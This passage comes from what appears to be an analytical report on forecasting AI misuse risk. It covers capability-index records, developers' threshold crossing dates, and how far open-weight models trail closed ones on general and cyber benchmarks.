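of its distance from the average. When both are 2 points, a model that scores 4 points above its rivals gets credit for 2. When the models are all equally good, τ is zero and every score moves to the average, which removes the bias. The drawback is that shrinkage also pulls down a model that really is far ahead, and this is the model a forecaster of misuse most needs to notice.

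A forecaster can also choose the leading model using half the benchmarks and measure its capability on the other half. Luck in the first half then can't raise the score in the second. But with half the data, the typical error is about 1.4 times as large, and the forecaster may pick the wrong leader.

Epoch AI's Bayesian method produces thousands of plausible sets of scores, and a forecaster can build a separate record from each set. This is a good way to get a range of crossing dates, because each set preserves the shared errors. However, the average of these records is even more biased than the record built from the central estimates, because each set adds new random variation and taking the maximum again selects scores that happen to be high. In the example with five equally good models and independent errors, the average record would be about 3.3 points too high instead of 2.3.

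Another option is to recognise a new leader only when it is clearly better than the old one. Epoch AI expects this would moderately lengthen several leads. Comparing the two models' intervals is a poor test because it ignores shared errors. In its work on open-weight models, Epoch AI instead resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time and compared the models within each resample, so that errors common to both largely cancelled out. Requiring a clear difference is useful for counting real changes of leader, but it is less suitable for crossing dates, because a forecaster who waits for clear evidence will recognise some crossings too late.

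### Untested models

Noisy scores make the record rise too early, but it can also rise too late when a new model's score is missing. A model needs several benchmark results before it can have an ECI, and these can take weeks to arrive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out on 24 April 2026 but still had no score in Epoch AI's data at the end of May. This didn't affect the record, because the model later scored about 150, below Kimi K2.6. When a late score arrives, the forecaster can add the model from its original access date, so the most recent weeks of any record are provisional.

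The index has no score for some models, such as Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4 that xAI released in July 2025. The ordinary Grok 4 scored 146.9, 0.6 points below the record at the time. OpenAI's Pro models have beaten their ordinary versions by 0.3 to 3.0 points, so Grok 4 Heavy may well have set a record that the index doesn't show.

If the first model to cross a threshold was not tested, the recorded crossing date will be too late, because it will be the date when a tested model first crossed. With a new leader about every seven weeks, missing one would typically make the recorded date about seven weeks late, provided the next leader is also above the threshold. A forecaster can list untested models beside the record and give each a provisional capability range based on the most closely related models.

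### Withdrawn models

A running maximum never falls, so using one assumes that a model stays available forever once the actor can use it. That is safe to assume only for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model may stop serving a country, or a government may force the developer to withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

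To allow for this, the forecaster gives each model an end date as well as a start date. If e(a,m) is the date on which actor a loses access to model m, the accessible set at date t contains the models for which

d(a,m) ≤ t < e(a,m).

The forecaster then recalculates the accessible frontier whenever the actor gains or loses a model. Losing the best model may lower the frontier only slightly if the second-best is close behind. On the September figures, an actor who lost Claude Fable 5 in June but could still use GPT-5.5 Pro would have dropped from 162.5 to 161.7. That actor would have stayed above a threshold of 160 but fallen back below a threshold of 162, while the running maximum would have remained above both.

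## Extrapolating the record and comparing crossing dates

A forecaster can extrapolate a running maximum by fitting a trend to the models that set records and extending it to the capability threshold. The same data show when each developer crossed a given level, and therefore how late a forecaster who followed only one developer would have been in noticing the first crossing.

### Fitting a line to the record

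The simplest trend is a straight line. If the line stands at α on a starting date t₀ and rises by s points a year, it reaches a threshold θ at

T = t₀ + (θ − α) / s.

In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, eight models set a record from GPT-5 (7 August 2025) onwards. The best-fitting line through their scores starts at an ECI of 149.2 on that date, rises by 14.2 points a year, and reaches 165 after 408 days, on 19 September 2026.

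The forecaster could instead fit a line to all 46 models in the table from the same period, including small, cheap ones. That line rises at nearly the same pace, 13.8 points a year, but lies more than 5 points lower, so it doesn't reach 165 until mid-February 2027, five months later. It forecasts when a typical new model will cross the threshold, which is of little use to someone preparing for misusers who choose the best one.

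GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and scored 166 in Lee's figures, so the forecast from the record-setters was about right, though partly by luck. With the scores from Epoch AI's September edition, the line through the record-setters up to April rises by 17 points a year and reaches 165 on 22 July, but the record was still 162.5 on 1 September. The forecast moved by two months mainly because GPT-5.5 Pro's score had risen by more than 2 points between the two editions. The newest record-setter has usually had the least testing, yet a change in its score affects the slope most because it is at the end of the line.

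### Putting an interval on the date

One way to estimate the uncertainty is to draw a random sample of models from the data, allowing repeats, then rebuild the record and refit the line. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 90% of the crossing dates gives a 90% interval. Epoch AI used this method to estimate the pace since April 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with an interval of 13 to 18.

At these paces, the wait is 3.3 to 4.6 months for a threshold 5 points above the line, and 20 to 28 months for one 30 points above, with a central estimate of 23. The interval extends further on the late side because the wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the pace, so a drop in pace delays the date by more than an equal rise brings it forward.

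This kind of interval covers uncertainty about the line but not the possibility that progress will stop following it. The eight record-setters in the May table typically miss their line by only 0.7 points, or about 18 days of progress, but that close fit is little evidence of how progress will go over the next two years.

Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warned that slower growth in computing power could slow progress, and that AI's contribution to research could speed it up.

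### The speed-up of 2024

The pace has probably changed at least once. To look for a change, Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 record-setters between December 2021 and December 2025:

R(t) = α + β₁t + β₂ max(0, t − τ).

The pace is β₁ before the date τ and β₁ + β₂ after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards.

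Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using two standard measures that penalise the extra complexity. Both favoured two lines. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setters 2,000 times, one measure favoured two lines in 90% of the samples and the other in about 80%. The date of the change from one line to the other is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

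Ho and colleagues found nearly the same change with their own version of the scale, but their detection method also reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average in simulated data where progress never sped up. The change they measured in real data, a factor of 1.95, fell just short of the doubling they required for a detection.

Other evidence makes a false alarm less likely. METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in several measures at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The analysis relied heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check.

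When the pace of progress changes, which pace a forecaster extrapolates can matter more than any other choice they make. On Epoch AI's figures, the record was 127.3 on 9 April 2024. At the old pace, it would have reached 150 around the end of 2026, but GPT-5 reached that level in August 2025, almost 17 months earlier. A forecast using the new pace would have given late September 2025, missing the actual date by about seven weeks. However, nobody could have known the new pace in April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that even a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models had only just begun to appear.

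### When each developer crossed

The table shows how many days after the first crossing each developer reached four levels, using the scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

| ECI level | First crossing | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 25 March 2025 | 22 | 0 | 188 | 106 | 122 |
| 150 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | 103 | 182 | 194 | 256 |
| 151 | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 0 | 79 | 91 | 153 |
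| 155 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | 14 | 0 | not by end of May | not by end of May |

A forecaster who followed only Anthropic would have recorded the crossing of 150 six months late but the crossing of 155 on time.

These delays depend heavily on the level chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.89, just short of 150. If it had reached 150, Anthropic's delay at that level would have been 109 days instead of 182. Google was first to 145 only because an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145.07. If that model had scored below 145, OpenAI would have crossed first and Google 50 days later.

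Averaging over many levels reduces the effect of such near misses. Across the twelve whole-number levels from 145 to 156, the average delay was 9 days for OpenAI, 60 for Google and 111 for Anthropic. OpenAI was first at six levels, Google was first at five, and OpenAI and Anthropic tied at the other. Following OpenAI alone would therefore have worked well during this period, but a forecaster would have had to pick OpenAI in advance.

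The scores are also uncertain. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.2 with an interval of 146.9 to 157.7, so it may really have crossed 151 on 7 October 2025, six weeks before Gemini 3 Pro.

### Lag and release timing

A developer may cross a threshold late because its technology is behind, or because its technology is equally good but its next model is not yet due for release.

Suppose three developers are all exactly on the same trend, and each releases a model every six months. The trend can cross the threshold at any point in a developer's cycle, so the average wait for that developer's next release is three months. If the three developers' releases are evenly staggered, one of them releases a model every two months, and the average wait for the first model above the threshold is one month. In general, with n developers that each release a model every L months, the average wait is

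L / 2n.

So a single-developer forecast would be two months late on average, even though no developer is behind the others. If the release dates are independent instead of evenly staggered, the average wait for the first model is L / (n + 1), or 1.5 months. If all three developers always release on the same day, the average wait is three months again, and following the whole group brings no benefit.

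Real releases sometimes bunch together. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a leading model between 13 and 24 November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so on 5 February 2026, which is why they crossed 155 on the same day.

We can roughly estimate how much of each delay came from technological lag and how much from release timing by assuming that a company's capability rises steadily between releases. Google's best score was 146.7 in June 2025 and 153.5 on 18 November, so it would have passed 150 around 25 August. On this estimate, Google's technology was 18 days behind OpenAI's at that level, and the other 85 days of its delay came from waiting for its next release. By the same estimate, Anthropic's 79-day delay in reaching 151 consisted of 21 days of lag and 58 days of waiting for a release.

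A delay caused by release timing is less reassuring than it seems, because the company may already have an unreleased model above the threshold. People with access to the company's internal models, or anyone who steals one, don't have to wait for the release.

### Forecasts from a single developer's series

The next table tests each series with two forecasts based on the May 2026 scores. The first uses records between the start of 2025 and 7 August 2025 to forecast when the series reaches an ECI of 155. The second uses records between 7 August 2025 and the end of May 2026 to forecast when it reaches 165. Each fit also includes the model that held the series' record at the start of the period.

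| Series | Forecast of 155 | Forecast of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 13 January 2026 | 19 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | 14 January 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| Google | 16 September 2025 | 20 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | 20 April 2026 | 25 September 2026 |

A model first reached 155 on 5 February 2026. The forecast for all developers was about three weeks early, and the one for OpenAI was almost identical because OpenAI had set most of the records. The forecast from Anthropic's series was two and a half months late. The one from Google's was almost five months early because Google's best score had jumped by nearly 9 points between January and March 2025, and the line projected that jump forward as part of a steady trend.

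By May 2026, the choice of series changed the forecast date for crossing 165 by only eight days, because Anthropic had been improving faster than the other developers and was catching up. Pooling developers' results therefore helps most when some developers are well behind, or when one has recently made an unusual jump.

Each fit uses three to eight models, and a forecaster in August 2025 would have had slightly different scores. The fits are a check on the method but can't establish how accurate it usually is.

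### When developers declared a crossing

Developers' own announcements give another set of crossing dates. In 2025, three companies strengthened their safeguards because of what their models might be able to do in biology:

- On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before.
- On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.
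- On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reported that it had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Someone who followed only Google's announcements would have heard of a crossing 71 days after Anthropic's.

However, the three companies were announcing different things. Anthropic's threshold was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use all four kinds of weapons. OpenAI's was for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Google set its early-warning level below its actual threshold to give itself time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI were also acting as a precaution. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model had.

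The order of the announcements doesn't match the order of general capability either. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.4 in Epoch AI's table, below OpenAI's o3 at 147.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145.1, which were already available. Opus 4 may have been unusually strong in biology, or Anthropic may have had a lower threshold or been more cautious. The earliest announcement is therefore mainly evidence of when the first company became worried enough to act, and a forecaster can't treat it as the crossing date for a common threshold.

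### A forecast about virology

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong track records. One question was when AI language models would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The question covered language models in general, so participants didn't have to guess which company would reach that level first.

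Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. Tests then found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it.

The forecasters were wrong by about five years or more, even though the question covered the right set of models. Considering all developers together can't correct a mistaken view of how fast the field is moving or how capable current models already are. The date also mattered because participants tied it to risk. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if models matched the virologists.

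A high test score does not establish that a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold in biology. A novice would need help with more than difficult questions about laboratory problems.

### The jump of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview provided a test of cyber forecasts in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the Cyber ECI trend, which would have reached the same level around early November 2026. The 90% interval for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

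Epoch AI's trend already included models from several developers, so following the whole field would not have prevented this surprise. Much of the jump came from four tests of how well models could exploit weaknesses or carry out simulated attacks.

The jump is harder to measure for finding new weaknesses. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious software weaknesses recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for weaknesses, and the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found the model no better than earlier tools. Earlier models might already have been close to a threshold based on finding weaknesses.

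People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a jump in general capability. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's own index. An analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, described in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, could explain the difference. Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and concluded that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend for all developers' models. On this account, Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead.

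Epoch AI's public scores support part of this explanation. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best publicly available model was 2.5 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. A new Anthropic model could therefore have been about two months ahead of the company's previous best without advancing the overall record.

But the conversion between the two scales is uncertain, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed that Naam's analysis was meaningful. *Over eight months of progress in two* adds that Anthropic may have optimised the model more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its score. It also suggests that the model may have been larger than its predecessors, in which case later models could return to a slower pace.

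A forecast of misuse also depends on who could use the model. Mythos Preview raised the accessible frontier in April only for Anthropic's partners and anyone who obtained access through them. The general public got GPT-5.5 on 23 April. That model was about three months ahead of the cyber trend, so the public's accessible frontier jumped less than half as far as it did for people with access to Mythos Preview.

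## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer can restrict who uses a closed model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But the restriction keeps a capability from other people only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and nobody can reverse that release.

The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore determines how long a capability stays under developers' control. For a capability threshold θ,

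T_open(θ) = T_closed(θ) + lag(θ),

where T_closed(θ) and T_open(θ) are the dates on which a closed and an open-weight model first reach it. If a closed model crosses the threshold on 1 January, a lag of four months means that an open-weight model crosses it in early May, and a lag of ten months means November. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems.

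### The main estimates

Epoch AI estimated the lag on the general ECI in October 2025 and again in May 2026. AISI compared models on its own cyber tests in July 2026. In October, Barry reported the lag on the Cyber ECI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale.

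| Estimate | Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

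For its first estimate, rounded to three months in the headline, Epoch AI averaged the time between closed and open-weight models reaching each ECI level. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, at 125, therefore counted as catching up with GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. The 90% interval for the average was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the lag itself varied a lot. It disappeared for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini. On the Progress Index, the same Llama model was 71 days behind at release.

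For the second estimate, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, found the best open-weight model available, and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. This test favored open-weight models, because a model could count as level with an older leader even if it was probably worse, as long as it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled scores.

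When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six. On 28 May, for example, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The record score was last below that on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the stricter rule gives a lag of 192 days. The average gap in scores was 8 ECI points, which also fits the six-month figure better, because it equals about six months of progress at 15.5 points a year.

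Because the two methods differ, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew.

### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open-weight model appeared during the next 29 days, so by 3 December open-weight models were 93 days behind. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) incorrectly gives the time the model took to catch up as 93 days instead of 64.

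The lag measured in this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If each new open-weight leader is g months behind on its release day, and a new one arrives every L months, the average lag is

g + L/2.

With g = 2 and L = 4, the lag rises from two months to six between releases and averages four. A daily average like Epoch AI's second estimate will therefore be longer than the lag at release, even when both use the same scores.

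A model can go on sale before its weights are published. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI began selling access to the model on 23 October but had only promised to publish the weights. Counting from that day would give a lag of 52 days, but Moonshot AI still controlled the model then. There was a similar gap with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.AI held back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

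Raschka's comparison also shows how much the lag depends on a few companies. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 1 December. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

### GLM-5.2 on different tests

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.AI published on 16 June 2026. One was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The last row of the table uses the September edition of the ECI.

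| Measure | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests in all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| General ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

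So the longest lag for this one model was twice the shortest.

AISI's short exercises gave the clearest cyber result. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every difficulty level, from novice to expert. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 exercises and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

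The simulated network had about 20 machines, and a complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore probably longer than seven months, the top of AISI's range.

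AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulations than exercises. It is also unclear from a stalled run whether the model lacked the cyber skill or couldn't keep a long task going. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations.

In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September, so the lag on its tests has narrowed. The current lag may be slightly shorter than the new figures, because AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which were also much cheaper to run. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before the jump of April 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

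### Later open-weight models

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, closed part of that distance. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting known software weaknesses. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%. In CAISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 had scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

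GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, add that it can develop complete attacks on software weaknesses by itself, an ability they first saw in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The two models may not be equally good at this. Counting Barry's lag of six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release would put it at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

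Kimi K3.1 Pro may trail closed models by more in cyber attacks than in general capability. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. If the reduction lasts, the model could be two months behind in general capability and much further behind in writing attack code. If further training can restore the ability, the general lag is the safer estimate for both.

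### A clock for each threshold

A forum study of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, measured the lag without combining the scores into one index. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross several thresholds, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to cross some of the same ones, on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each of those was about 4.3 months.

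When the same two models started and stopped several clocks on one benchmark, the researchers counted only one. They also rejected a result if some untested model would probably have crossed first and changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to restore a result it had rejected. About 110 results remained.

By 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

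This method can give a longer lag than looking back from an open-weight model's score. Suppose a closed model reaches 20% on a test in January and another reaches 40% in July. If the first open-weight model to pass either threshold scores 42% in December, the lags are 11 months and 5 months, which average 8. Counting only the 40% threshold gives 5 months. But the researchers used the same method for public and private benchmarks, so the method can't explain the difference between them.

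They found that both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since. yaroslavvb's comparison using the Intelligence Index shows almost the opposite. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and later leading open models were mostly two to three and a half months behind. Part of the difference may come from applying a 2026 version of the index to old models. yaroslavvb notes that early models score so low on today's hard tests that their order becomes unreliable. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* instead divides the history into eras and uses benchmarks that mattered in each.

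### Public and private tests

Public benchmarks may understate the lag because developers of open-weight models train more heavily towards well-known tests. Even a modest boost in score can hide months of lag. Suppose closed models reached 60% on a test a year ago and 70% six months ago. An open-weight model that would score 60% without practice on similar questions is a year behind, but if practice lifts its score to 70%, it appears to be only six months behind.

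CAISI's software tests give this explanation some support. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 81% to 75% on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 78% to 42% on PortBench.

Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so comparing odds (the share passed divided by the share failed) is fairer. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one, but Claude Opus 4.8's were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both. The two tests also involve different kinds of work, so training towards public tests may not explain all of GPT-5.5's larger lead on PortBench.

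Faulty hosting lowers an open-weight model's score, which makes the lag look larger than it is. This is especially likely on private tests because their owners often rely on outside hosts, so some of the extra lag on these tests could come from faulty hosting.

CAISI reduced this problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It then checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published results. The choice of prompt still affected scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.AI for the maths tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

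Not all the private tests are fully private, either. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI had to send its questions through companies' services to test closed models. Any advantage from this would go to closed models and make the lag look too long. However, the forum study's researchers speculate that open-weight models are even further behind on real work than on private tests, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from customers.

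A forecaster of misuse should give more weight to private tests, since a misuser's task is unlikely to be on a public benchmark. But a public agency that prepares for a lag of ten months will be six months late if the lag is actually four, so it makes sense to plan for four months while treating ten as a real possibility.

### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model has just matched. When DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, this lag was 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. For o1-preview in September 2024, it was also 4.3 months, but no one could have known that until January 2025.

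People who prepare for misuse usually need the forward-looking lag, but all the estimates above look backward, so they are slow to reflect a jump by closed models. When Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, the backward-looking lag stayed the same that day, because the release didn't change when closed models had first reached the level of the best open-weight model. But open-weight models now had much further to go to catch up. About three months later, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, still far below Mythos Preview's 57%. Because that gap hadn't closed, its length in time was still unknown, and no backward-looking average could include it.

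Dating each completed gap by the closed model's date would make the problem worse. Suppose that half of all gaps last 4 months and half last 10, so the true average is 7. Of the gaps that opened six months ago, only the 4-month ones have closed. A researcher who counted only completed gaps would report a 4-month average for that period and might conclude that open-weight models were catching up.

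The forum study avoids this false trend by recording each gap by the open-weight model's date. A forecaster who wants the forward-looking lag can keep gaps that haven't closed in the data as minimum values. A gap that opened six months ago and hasn't closed is evidence that the lag can exceed six months. Standard statistical methods for incomplete waiting times can use such gaps.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

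Around June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the backward-looking lag on the Intelligence Index. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that the lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024 and that a line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026. If that trend continued, an open-weight model would match the best closed models by then.

Dborin's forecast did not come true. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the Progress Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, which put the open-weight model 93 days behind. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, the measure Dborin had extrapolated.

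The forecast had looked much better in October, when Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had stronger models on the index. Artificial Analysis uses different evaluations in different versions of the index, which may also have widened the gap in points.

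Dborin, who had doubted the forecast from the start, repeated the calculation on all 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. This also helps explain why the Intelligence Index and the forum study show opposite trends.

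The lag in coding could not keep falling at the same pace, because only a month or two was left to close. A straight line extended past December would have shown open-weight models pulling further and further ahead of closed ones. Eliminating the lag is also harder than shortening it, because an open-weight model has to match the newest closed model, and the record has recently changed hands about every seven weeks.

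A forecast that assumed a constant lag of just under five months would have been more accurate for 3 December, but it could still have left defenders unprepared. They would have expected an open-weight model to match Claude Fable 5.1 in late January 2027, almost three months after Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on the Progress Index.

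## DeepSeek-R1 and later Chinese releases as tests of forecasts

In January 2025, open-weight models also caught up sooner than many people expected, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models with o1-preview only four months earlier.

### Expectations in late 2024

In late 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models from a year earlier. TIME gave the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

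OpenAI then seemed to pull further ahead. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. In tests by Epoch AI, o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard competition math problems.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…* (2024) asked on 7 October whether a Chinese model would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The final combined estimate of its 88 forecasters was 30%. R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, less than four months after the question opened. The forecasters had put a 70% chance on this not happening, but that doesn't prove their estimate was bad, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

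*State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), published on 10 October, made a better forecast. One of its ten predictions for the following year was that an open alternative to o1 would surpass o1 on a range of benchmarks (Fortune, 2024).

The prediction market *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat OpenAI's o1 model?* had already taken bets when its creator specified that the open model had to beat o1-preview, not the stronger o1. Several traders objected, because an open model could beat the two at quite different times.

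There was some warning. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024. On 27 December, in The Wall Street Journal's *China's AI Startups Are Gaining on U.S. Rivals* (2024), the entrepreneur Andrew Carr said that DeepSeek's researchers had worked out how to build such a model within a few months, and that many of his colleagues were surprised.

### What R1 could do

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December. The main step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and an automatic check scored them, for example by comparing a final answer with the correct one. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes further stages that made the reasoning easier to read and improved the model's writing.

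DeepSeek published results for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six of them. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. In January 2025, Epoch AI judged that o1 was probably still slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish results that favour their own models. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and anyone could download its weights.

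It's harder to say when open-weight models caught up. R1 was the first open-weight model to pass some of the thresholds that o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier. But on SemiAnalysis' composite of reasoning benchmarks, R1 was initially 12.1 points behind, and open models didn't close that gap until an updated version of R1 came out in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, no open model, including both versions of R1, had caught up with o1 after 11 months.

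Which forecast looks best depends on the test. The table adds four possible lags to o1-preview's release date. Only the two longest were available as estimates in late 2024. The six-month lag is Epoch AI's January 2025 estimate for DeepSeek, and the seven-month lag is a later average for Chinese models.

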